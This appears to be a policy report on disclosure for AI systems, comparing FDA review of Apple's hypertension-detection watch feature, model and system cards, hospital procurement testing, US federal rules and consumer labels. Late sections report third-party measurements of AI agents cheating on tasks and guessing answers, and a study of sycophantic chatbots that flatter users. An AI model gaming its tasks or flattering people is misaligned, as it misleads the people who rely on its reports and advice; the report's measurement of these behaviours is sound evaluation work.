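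Her proposal has practical problems. A company asked why it withheld a model from a government institute will give a respectable reason, and the AI Office can't check whether it is the real one. The list could also grow too long to be useful. If ten companies each recorded 40 choices for four models a year, the Office would receive 1,600 entries. It would do better to ask only about choices that could reverse a verdict, and to also require the result under the main alternative. For the biology test, the entry would read "65%, or 40% if refusals count as failures", and an official could see at once that the verdict depended on how the company counted refusals.

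## How the FDA divides evidence among reviewers, clinicians and patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews companies' evidence for most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale, when it can still reject them. Some of these devices now consist only of software. In September 2025, the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of hypertension (high blood pressure). The agency's reviewers received a confidential file on the feature, while everyone else received much less evidence.

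### A watch that looks for high blood pressure

An optical sensor on the watch records the wearer's pulse. A model gives each recording a risk score, and software on the phone looks for a pattern in the scores over 30-day periods. If it finds one, the wearer gets a notification of possible hypertension.

Apple applied through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For the comparison, Apple chose Viz HCM, which searches hospital ECGs for a rare disease of the heart muscle. The two products use different sensors to look for different diseases, and only Viz HCM is for clinicians. Apple argued that each product flags a single condition for further tests, and that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA (2025) accepted the equivalence in its clearance letter, 202 days after receiving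 the application.

Apple's full file is confidential, but the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists what such files should contain and what other readers should get.

| Reader | Document | Recommended content | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviewers | Marketing submission | Data, model design, study protocols and results, risk file, security tests, pictures or video of the screens | Whether to allow the sale |
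| The public | Public summary | Type of model, data, accuracy and limits, without trade secrets | Whether the FDA's decision made sense |
| Clinicians | Labelling | What the output means, accuracy for different groups, known limits, installation | Whether to use the device, and how far to rely on a result |
| Patients and caregivers | Plain-language labelling | Instructions, risks and limits | Whether to use the device, and what to do next |

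Under the draft, companies should also set their study protocols in advance and justify any repeated test. This would expose a company that ran a test eighteen times and reported only the one pass. Reviewers can ask for more information if the file doesn't satisfy them.

For a 510(k) device, the company writes the public summary, much as an AI company writes its own system card. Apple's summary for its hypertension feature is 12 pages long. Apple first trained a model on unlabelled sensor data from over 86,000 people, then trained it to recognise hypertension using home blood pressure readings from over 9,800. In the clinical study, the feature notified 41.2% of the people who had hypertension (its sensitivity) and sent no notification to 92.3% of those who did not (its specificity). About 71% of the notifications were correct.

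Apple (2025) also told the public that it expected the feature to notify over a million people with undiagnosed hypertension within a year, though it added that the feature would not detect every case. If the study's rates held, a million correct notifications would come with about 410,000 false alarms, and the feature would miss another 1.4 million people with hypertension. Apple advises anyone who gets a notification to log their blood pressure, so a false alarm does fairly little harm, but the people the feature misses get no such prompt.

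### Why 41% was good enough

Apple's feature misses most cases of hypertension, but the FDA could clear it because of its intended use, which is what the company claims the device is for. The more detailed "indications for use" name the condition and the people the device is meant for. Apple's feature is for adults aged 22 and over who are not pregnant and have not been diagnosed with hypertension. It doesn't diagnose hypertension or track whether treatment works, and "the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension."

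About 30% of the people in the study's main analysis had hypertension. Among those who got no notification, 22% still had it. A claim that the feature could rule out hypertension would therefore have been false on the same data.

IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, gives a screening decision that no clinician has to interpret, and a negative result tells the doctor to rescreen the patient in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. A missed case could go untreated for a year, so the device needed much higher sensitivity than Apple's. It achieved 87.4% in a study of 900 patients, as MobiHealthNews' *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* reports. The images came from ten primary care sites, the kind of place where doctors without training in eye disease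 would use the device.

### What Japan published about the same feature

Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, approved Apple's feature in November 2025 based on a US study with almost identical results. PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026) includes the pass marks set before the study, 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity. According to Innolitics, a consultancy, the FDA's public summary reports that the feature met its endpoints but doesn't give the targets. The pass marks let readers see that the feature passed comfortably on sensitivity and narrowly on specificity, where the lower end of the margin of error was 90.6%.

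The PMDA also published the counts behind the percentages. The watch collected too little data on 83 people, of whom 15 had hypertension and 68 did not. The analysis counted the 15 as misses and left out the 68. If it had counted the 68 as errors, specificity would have been 87.6% and the feature would have failed. Leaving them out was reasonable, because no alert is the correct result for a person without hypertension. Evaluators make the same kind of choice when they decide whether to count a model's refusals as failures, and readers can check either choice only if they have the counts.

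Individual users may care most about the subgroup results. After adjustment for other differences, the feature's sensitivity in people under 60 was about two-thirds of its sensitivity in older people. If it caught half the cases among people over 60, it would catch about a third among younger people. The absence of an alert is therefore even less reassuring for a 35-year-old than the overall sensitivity suggests.

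The FDA cleared the feature for lay users, but doctors will encounter it when a patient comes in with a notification. Japan made its approval conditional on Apple working with academic societies so that users and health professionals understand what the feature can and can't do, an understanding that publishing a number doesn't ensure by itself.

### Approving updates before they exist

The FDA also approved Apple's predetermined change control plan. Such a plan describes each planned change, the tests the new version must pass, and the likely effect on benefits and risks. Apple doesn't need another application to release an update that follows the plan. If a change departs from the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, Apple needs a new clearance, and selling the update without one would break the law.

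A hypothetical plan for the watch could let Apple retrain the model on new data as long as sensitivity stays at or above 41% and specificity at or above 92%. Apple could then immediately release a version with 48% sensitivity and 92.5% specificity, but not one with 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity, which would find more cases but roughly double the false alarms. Apple would have to apply again to offer the feature to teenagers, because that would change who it is for.

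A plan should compare every update with the version the regulator reviewed. If it let each version lose one percentage point of sensitivity against the previous version, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 41% to 31% without breaking the plan's rules.

Reviewers know exactly what a company may change, but the public might not know. The FDA (2025) records only "Yes" in its public database entry for the feature to show that it authorised a plan for these changes.

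### Final, draft and still under discussion

The rules for AI devices are less settled than the long list of cleared products might suggest.

| Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Change control plans | Final guidance, August 2025 |
| Submissions, labelling, monitoring and the sample model card | Draft guidance, January 2025 |
| Transparency principles, with Canadian and UK regulators | Guiding principles |
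| Generative AI in devices | Discussion paper, August 2026; draft guidance planned |

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers every main route to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The broader draft was once on the agency's B-list, for documents it would publish if resources allowed. It is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final guidance contains mostly recommendations. The legal duties, including a duty to give users adequate directions, come from the underlying statutes and regulations.

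The joint principles cover intended use, inputs, outputs, performance, limitations and monitoring, according to *Physics-Informed and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Nanomaterial-Based Biosensors*, a review of medical sensors. The FDA's draft guidance defines transparency as communicating relevant information to the appropriate people "in a manner that they can understand and act on". FDA scientists who worked on a definition of transparency noted that few AI products carried information that made sense to consumers, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*.

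The draft's sample model card describes a fictional program that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". The card lists the intended users, the accuracy with margins of error, and the patients left out of the study, such as those with pacemakers. It includes a warning that only 10% of participants were under 40. Each hospital first tries the program for a month on some of its own patients. After that, an automatic check every six months alerts the hospital and the company if performance falls outside the expected range.

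The best part of the sample is a paragraph beside the optional card that gives the program's accuracy in numbers of patients. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have Disease X, and the program finds 168 of them but wrongly flags 136 who don't have it. Most readers will find this easier to use than "sensitivity 84%, specificity 83%", and it resembles the drug fact boxes that researchers have tested with the public.

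The FDA supports transparency partly with evidence that it more than doubles people's willingness to use a device. Willingness is a poor measure of success, because a tidy card might make people as willing to use a bad device as a good one. A better experiment would give people cards for both and check whether they chose the good one. The FDA's draft is more careful when it warns that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it. The same concern applies to AI companies that disclose a serious weakness in a system card and release the model anyway.

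### What the public summaries leave out

Researchers scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2024. They gave each summary up to 17 points for reporting how the company built the model and how well it worked, and the average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half reported no measure of performance. By that standard, Apple's summary is unusually informative.

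Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA issued principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, and other changes over the same period could have contributed to the rise. This suggests that companies don't publish much more just because a regulator recommends it.

Other reviews found similar reporting gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices. It found detailed performance results for 46.1% and data on race or ethnicity for 3.6%, according to *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of devices lacked demographic information about study participants. A clinician with an elderly patient usually could not find out whether the company had tested the device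 on anyone of that age.

Carey points out in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA withholds most of what companies submit. Its reviewers may therefore have known more than the public did, but the low scores alone can't show whether they did. A company may have tested its device separately on older patients and shown the reviewers the results, or it may never have run that test, and the public summary can look the same in both cases.

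Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist. Only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested for whether they improved patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Publishing every confidential file would not supply the missing evidence. Regulators need to know whether evidence is confidential and could be disclosed, or whether it would require new studies.

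How much the public loses depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether the watch feature is broadly fit for its purpose can reasonably rely on the FDA, provided the agency rejects most bad devices. But clearance is a single verdict for everyone in the intended population. However diligent the reviewers were, a 35-year-old needs the results by age to know how much less likely the feature is to catch her hypertension.

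### Could a frontier model have a label?

A frontier model has no single intended use because, as HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes, generative systems accept open-ended requests. An accuracy of 41% is acceptable for a watch that suggests a blood pressure check, but nobody could judge whether it was acceptable for a model whose only stated use is to be "a helpful assistant".

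The FDA has not solved this problem either. As of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. In August, the FDA requested public comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which does not commit the agency to any policy. It received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

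*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an approach centered on evaluating the finished product that people use, for a stated purpose. Risk would depend on how severe the consequences of a wrong output are and how much the system does by itself, from giving information to acting without supervision. The same model could therefore need much more evidence in one product than in another. Companies would run benchmarks, then confirm the results with real patients or clinicians. One option is a "shadow deployment", in which the system processes real cases without affecting anyone's care.

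The developer of the underlying model might give the FDA a file about it. But submitting the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Lenz objects that the paper skips the basic question of how a company should set pass marks for a system whose outputs vary. She also doubts that the agency will accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, since it has suggested this trade before and been reluctant to make it.

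Frontier developers could adopt the label without the rest of the FDA's system. For the chatbot that answers questions about medicine doses, a label might read: "For adults asking in English about common painkillers. Not for children, pregnancy or injected drugs. No dangerous answers in 3,000 tests, so probably fewer than 1 in 1,000." It would also name the versions of the model and filter that the company tested. If only 60 of the 3,000 questions concerned children, the label would have to exclude them. A pharmacy chain would find this much more useful than a general score for medical knowledge, and a company could write similar labels for a dozen common uses.

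Labels would not cover the most serious risks, because someone who wants to break into a town's water supply will ignore the intended use. The company still needs evidence about what the model can do when misused, so labels would have to supplement a system card's sections on dangerous capabilities.

Frequent updates are a more manageable problem. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about three new models during a review as long as the one for Apple's watch. A change control plan could cover a new filter or revised instructions, with the company repeating the label's tests each time. It would work badly for a new generation of model, because the company can't fully describe the model's abilities in advance. The company would have to test the label's claims again from scratch.

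The FDA's greatest advantage is that it can stop a company from selling a device if the company withholds the evidence. A frontier developer could publish labels for the uses where its model does well and declare every other use "unintended", even while millions of people ask it about medicines. Developers can see roughly what people use their models for, so a fairer rule would make them write labels for the most common uses in which a wrong answer can cause serious harm, including those their terms of service discourage.

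## What companies building on a model need

A hospital that builds a model into its own software has to find out whether the model works on its patients' records, whether the model could change without notice, and who pays when it fails. A system card is a poor guide to all three, because the developer wrote it without knowing who would build on the model, or how.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise each patient's record for the admitting doctor, 50,000 times a year. The most dangerous common error is leaving out something important, such as an allergy to penicillin. The hospital would get the model through its record-keeping software, so it would have a contract with the software vendor but not with the model's developer.

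### A trial on 400 old records

The vendor offers two models, and Model A scores better on medical exam questions. The hospital runs both on the same 400 old records, and its doctors compare each summary with the full record. Model A leaves out something important in 20 summaries (5%) and Model B in 8 (2%). A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, and over a year Model A would produce 2,500 faulty summaries and Model B 1,000. Choosing by exam score would have led the hospital to the wrong model, because the exam measures medical knowledge, whereas a summary depends on spotting one line in a long record.

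The doctors then look for the cause of each error. In six records, both models missed an allergy that appeared only in a scanned letter, because the hospital's software never sends scans to the model. Once the hospital fixes this, Model B's errors fall from eight to two, or 0.5%. The hospital could not have learned about the other six from any document the developer provided, because its own system caused them. Two errors in 400 is still weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, or nearly 800 faulty summaries a year.

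At 15 minutes per record, this trial takes 100 hours of doctors' time for each model.

### When the model changes

The result applies only to the version the hospital tested. The developer may replace the model or add a filter, and the vendor may change the instructions or switch to a cheaper model. Developers tend to document a model as it is at release. For *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read ten model cards, five of which earlier studies had praised. All ten covered the quality of the training or testing, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time.

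The hospital can watch for changes itself, but this is slow. Suppose doctors check 100 new summaries a week and investigate if three or more leave out something important. At the normal rate of 0.5%, they would have a false alarm less than once a year. If an update raised the rate to 2%, the check would have a 32% chance of catching it in the first week and 79% within four weeks. By then the model would have produced about 77 faulty summaries.

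Advance notice is much better, as long as the old version stays available while the hospital repeats its trial. At Anthropic's recent pace of a new version every two months, the trials would take 600 hours a year. Most hospitals would rather skip some versions, so they also need to know how long the vendor will support the old one.

The hospital should also record which model version wrote each summary. Because the version name returned with each answer is only the supplier's claim, the hospital can also send the same few test records every week and look for a sudden change in the answers, much as auditors compare a model's statistical signature.

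These records become essential after an incident. Suppose the developer discovers that one version dropped the last pages of any record longer than 200 pages from 3 to 9 March. A notice giving the dates, the version and the type of record would let the hospital narrow its search from 50,000 summaries to about 960, and then to about 50 if one record in twenty is that long. A notice that said only "We have resolved an issue affecting some long documents" would be nearly useless. The incident reports required by European and Californian law go to governments, so a hospital can count on a notice only if its contract requires one.

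### The price of a guarantee

Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year and a patient wins $2 million over a missed allergy, the vendor would owe at most $200,000 under that limit. Banks have a similar problem because they must validate the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the method secret.

A guarantee is also evidence about the model. Suppose one faulty summary in 10,000 leads to a $2 million claim. A vendor that expects 1,000 faulty summaries a year would expect claims to cost about $200,000 a year, while one that expects 250 would expect about $50,000. A vendor that privately expects the higher number will charge more for the guarantee or refuse to give one. The hospital may therefore learn more from the vendor's answer than from its brochure, although a small vendor might refuse simply because a single claim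 could bankrupt it.

### What federal agencies must ask for

The US government has more bargaining power than any hospital. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out what federal agencies must request when they buy a language model. It implements an executive order against "woke AI" that requires models to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty.

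Agencies must request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that break the two principles

The first three are documents that developers commonly publish, so an agency may get the same system card as everyone else. If the planned use calls for it, an agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, the instructions built into the system, the types of output that filters block, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It can ask resellers to disclose any filters, instructions or training they added. A hospital would want that information from its software vendor too.

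The enforcement clause is the most useful part for other buyers. OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A hospital could do the same with a maximum omission rate. But the memorandum is about bias and truthfulness, and none of the four minimum items has to include an error rate for the agency's own task. Agencies need only consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features, and the memorandum doesn't call for incident notices.

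It remains in force until 11 December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, then drafted its own AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of it, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, includes some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon issued guidance on applying the two principles.

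### The label that hospitals are about to lose

US law has given hospitals a way to get better information than this. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that they supply. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review. A law firm writing on Mondaq concluded that language models would probably count as predictive tools if the software maker supplied them to support decisions, so the rule might well have covered the summary tool.

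| What a buyer wants to know | Minimum under M-26-04 | Source attributes |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Acceptable use policy | Intended use and patients; uses outside its scope |
| How well does it work? | Benchmark scores, if the card has them | How the developer validated it, and the results |
| What did it learn from? | A summary, if the card has one | A description of the data, including any use of demographic data |
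| Who paid for it? | Not requested | The source of funding |
| Who will maintain it? | Not requested | Plans for maintenance and monitoring |

The government is now abolishing this requirement. ONC, the health department's technology office, first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and, in a separate revision, the AI "model card" requirements. The final rule removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model card requirements. It also ends software makers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, confirms that the rule appeared on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December 2026.

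ONC justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) agrees that clinicians rarely opened the cards but considers this irrelevant, because the real readers were the teams that buy software and oversee its safety. Some public comments on the proposal made the same argument, and a large majority of the comments opposed the removal. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's device review.

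The critics have the better argument. If doctors on a night shift ignore a document that a purchasing committee needs, it makes sense to stop displaying it at the bedside but keep the document. The expected savings of $1.55 billion aren't decisive either, because they cover the whole rule, not just the labels.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a two-doctor practice can't, and 78% of office-based physicians also use certified software. A legal requirement gave small buyers the same information as large ones, but contracts will not.

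Hospitals will also have to keep their own records of how often staff overrule a tool. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to review requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. They therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. That error rate would be far too high if the AI was meant to make the final decision, but tolerable if it was only meant to approve the easy cases and pass on the others. Outsiders know these figures only because Medicare kept a record and a civil liberties group sued to obtain it.

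### Open-weight models and their cards

A hospital could avoid some of these problems by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained model for anyone to run. The model then can't change unless the hospital changes it, and the hospital knows exactly which version wrote each summary. But the hospital usually gives up any guarantee and has to rely on whatever the developer wrote in the model card.

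*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% had fields about safety, but only 183 of the cards contained any of the researchers' keywords for harmful bias. The safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer tested, which failures it saw or what made them more likely. A hospital can't turn such a warning into an error rate, or even a list of things to test.

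The cards also rarely explain where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones. If someone later finds that the larger model tends to drop allergies from long records, a hospital using the smaller one can't know that its model may have inherited the fault. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would list these influences. The EU requires developers to give information to companies that build on their models, and its documentation form puts this duty into practice. But Chae and colleagues point out that the duty generally doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk.

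Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly model cards covered governance (R² < 0.01). The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more of the safety keywords than Alibaba's Qwen. Counting keywords is a crude way to measure depth, because "we did not test for bias" scores as well as a page of results. The sample also contains only popular models, so it can't show whether obscure ones have worse cards. Still, the finding shows that a hospital shouldn't treat a million downloads as a sign that a model is properly documented.

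### Buyers want one scale

Buyers also want to compare models before they spend 100 hours testing one, but model and system cards make this difficult. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected about 476,000 words from 22 of these cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, published by the newsletter Free Systems, and tried to condense the most useful parts into cards the size of a Pokémon card. At 250 words a minute, the originals would take about 32 hours to read.

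Model cards are also hard to compare. Some report dozens of numerical tests and others a handful, and developers often test different things. Even when two cards report the same benchmark, the developers may have used different versions, tools or amounts of reasoning. Suppose one developer reports 91% on a medical test with web search and maximum reasoning, and another reports 88% with neither. The first score is of little use to a hospital that needs summaries within seconds and won't allow web searches, and the second model may well be the better choice.

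Developers have a fair reason to test different things. Campsie and colleagues note that they often invent new tests because the old ones no longer capture the abilities or risks that concern them. A test that every developer must run has to be general enough to suit every model, and it soon loses its value if they all train for it. The more closely a test fits one use or risk, the harder it is to find a competitor's result on the same test.

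Scoring disclosure instead of performance is one way to get a single scale. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models and how people use them. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, although part of the fall may come from new criteria and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek. A hospital can use the index to judge which supplier is likely to answer its questions, but a company could score 95 by thoroughly documenting a model that misses half of patients' allergies.

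Outside testers can measure performance by running the same test on every model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on factual questions it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These differences matter to federal agencies because their models are supposed to acknowledge uncertainty, but an agency could collect every document on OMB's minimum list without learning about these differences.

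The rate is easy to misread, because it leaves out the questions that a model gets right. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is

wrong answers = (1 − share answered correctly) × guessing rate

A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest is wrong 18% of the time. One that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest is wrong 7% of the time, but it leaves more than half the questions unanswered. A hospital might prefer the second model for questions about drug doses. The figures are less relevant to summaries, because the model is given the record and doesn't need to answer from memory.

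The security company Gray Swan found even larger differences in how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across the 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Twenty-five scenarios are too few to predict how an agent would behave in a particular hospital, but a buyer considering Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash should at least ask about the cheating.

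Astra thus had the highest rate of guessing among those four models and the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests. Buyers need to see the two rates separately, because an average would hide the one that matters more for their use. A hospital should care more about cheating if it wants an agent to book follow-up appointments and truthfully report having done so, and more about guessing if it wants answers to doctors' factual questions.

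Buyers can get results that are both comparable and specific if they give up on a scale that works for everybody. A hospital needs to compare models on summarising records, even if the results are no use to a law firm. Twenty hospitals could each contribute 100 records, with the patients' identities removed, and run every candidate model on all 2,000 with the same settings. At 15 minutes per record, checking one model would take each hospital 25 hours instead of 100, and the sample would be five times as large. The hospitals would have to keep the records secret from developers, who might otherwise train their next models on them. Each hospital would still have to test its own software, since a shared trial could not have found the missing scans.

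## What users and other affected people need

A hospital can test a summary tool on 400 old records before it signs a contract, but a patient whose allergy the tool might leave out can't test it and may not know the hospital has it. Someone who chats with a model at home has more control than the patient, while the owner of a website that an AI agent attacks has less.

| Group | What they can decide | What they need to know |
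|---|---|---|
| People who use the model | Whether to rely on an answer, check it or stop using the product | Known failures in plain words; which answers to check; what happens to their conversations |
| People judged or served through it | Whether to refuse, ask for a human, complain or sue | That a model was involved; what it contributed; the main reasons for the decision; whom to contact |
| People who never touch it | How to protect themselves; whether to complain or sue | That something has gone wrong; what it affected; who is responsible |

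Users mostly need to know when to check an answer. The chatbot that answered 3,000 questions about medicine doses without a failure could still give a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000. If a wrong dose means two days of illness, relying on the chatbot could cause an average of almost three minutes of illness per question, so it is worth taking 30 seconds to read the packet. For children's doses, where the tests could not rule out a failure rate of one in 20, the average could be over two hours. Few parents will do this calculation, but the company can do it for them and write "Always check a child's dose against the packet."

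Users also need to know how a company uses their conversations so they can decide what to type. For example, OpenAI tests new models on recent ChatGPT conversations, which users could hardly guess from a general statement that a company uses data to improve its products.

The patient needs facts about her own case. If the tool left out her penicillin allergy, she needs the summary that the doctor read, her full record, and the name of someone at the hospital who can explain the difference. The tool's average error rate won't help her, except perhaps in court, where it could show that the hospital knew about such errors.

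### The drug facts box

The best evidence that a short document can improve people's decisions comes from medicine. The doctors Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested a "drug facts box", a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms in numbers, in two randomised trials published in 2009. In one trial, 231 American adults saw real advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better. Some saw the usual small print, while others saw a facts box instead. The researchers asked which drug they would take if both were free. With the box, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% without it.

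The other trial used advertisements for drugs that prevent heart disease. With the box, 72% of people could correctly state how much a statin lowers the risk, compared with 9% without it. Of the people without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

A good drug facts box can also make a drug look bad. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces one for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The box shows that the two main trials together found no meaningful benefit over placebo for memory, reasoning or functioning, and it gives the numbers for serious harms, including brain swelling or bleeding.

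The comparison with a placebo matters because a list of side effects doesn't show which ones the drug causes. If 10% of people get headaches on the drug and 10% get them on a placebo, the drug probably isn't the cause. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* (2018) found in a randomised survey that new kinds of leaflet, including facts boxes, were better than standard leaflets at helping people understand which side effects the drug causes.

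System cards mostly compare a new model with older models. A parent who wants to know how much medicine to give a child would learn more from a comparison with what they would otherwise do, such as "Of 1,000 parents who asked the chatbot, 4 gave a dangerous dose, compared with 9 of 1,000 who read the packet." Those numbers are invented, and a company could get real ones only by running a trial with parents. If the packet were safer, the company would have to advise people not to use its product for this purpose.

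### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Labels on AI products have a weaker record. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters users and tends to agree with them. One group saw no label. The others saw a notice that the system was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning about the effects of sycophancy.

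The basic notice made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings made people trust the system slightly less and see it as less objective. The largest effect was 0.18 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of the unwarned group to about the 43rd percentile. Six of the nine reductions were smaller than 0.15, the smallest effect of interest the researchers had set in advance. People who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for, and the warnings had little effect on how much the AI's advice influenced them.

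The heartburn box gave people two options and the numbers to choose between them. A warning that a chatbot flatters people doesn't show them which of its answers are flattery, which may be why the warning changed so little. A label that suggested an action might work better, though it would take another trial to find out. For example, the label could suggest that someone asking about a quarrel with her sister describe it again from her sister's side, to see whether the chatbot still sides with the person asking.

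Labels can also make people more trusting without improving their judgement. This is the weakness in the FDA's evidence that transparency makes people more willing to use a device. Suppose half of the people offered a good chatbot rely on it, and so do half of those offered a bad one. A label then raises both figures to 80%. A survey would show that trust had risen, but 30 more people in every hundred offered the bad chatbot would be relying on it. The heartburn trial could detect this problem because it counted how many people chose the better drug.

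### Short labels and complete ones

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley told NTIA that long model and system cards are important but "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". One alternative is a label like the one on packaged food, such as the software company Twilio's "AI Nutrition Facts".

Food labels can be short because most shoppers care about the same few things, such as sugar and salt. With a frontier model, different failures matter to different people. Suppose a company knows of 50 serious failures, each affecting a different 2% of users. A label that listed five of them would cover only 10% of users, and the rest might conclude that they had nothing to worry about. A label that listed all 50 would cover everyone, but few people would read far enough to find the failure that concerned them.

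An app can avoid much of this conflict by showing each warning when it becomes relevant. When a parent mentions a child, the chatbot's app could display "We have tested few questions about children. Check the packet." The full list could stay on a public page for doctors, journalists and consumer groups. This works only if the app recognises the situation, and people tend to ignore warnings that appear too often. The warnings also don't help the hospital patient, who never sees the app.

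### Rights under the EU AI Act

European law gives some rights to people in the patient's position as well as to users. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the article also covers AI-generated content, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, deepfakes, and text on matters of public interest. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

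The dates are complicated because the EU postponed parts of the Act in July 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

| Duty or right | Date |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Notices about emotion recognition, biometric sorting, deepfakes and public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
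| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper, but possibly of no use until 2 December 2027 |
| Telling people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them | 2 December 2027 |

According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the extra four months for marking content apply only to systems on the market before 2 August.

The required disclosure that people are dealing with AI resembles the basic notice in the sycophancy trial, so it probably won't make many people more careful. It still matters to someone who would otherwise believe a nurse was answering.

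The usefulness of image labels depends on whether people trust whoever applies them. In focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants had little confidence in automatic detection or worried that AI developers might interfere with it. The study also found that people easily lose trust in labels once they see a wrong one. A missing label proves little about whether an image is AI-generated, since companies don't have to label images made before 2 August.

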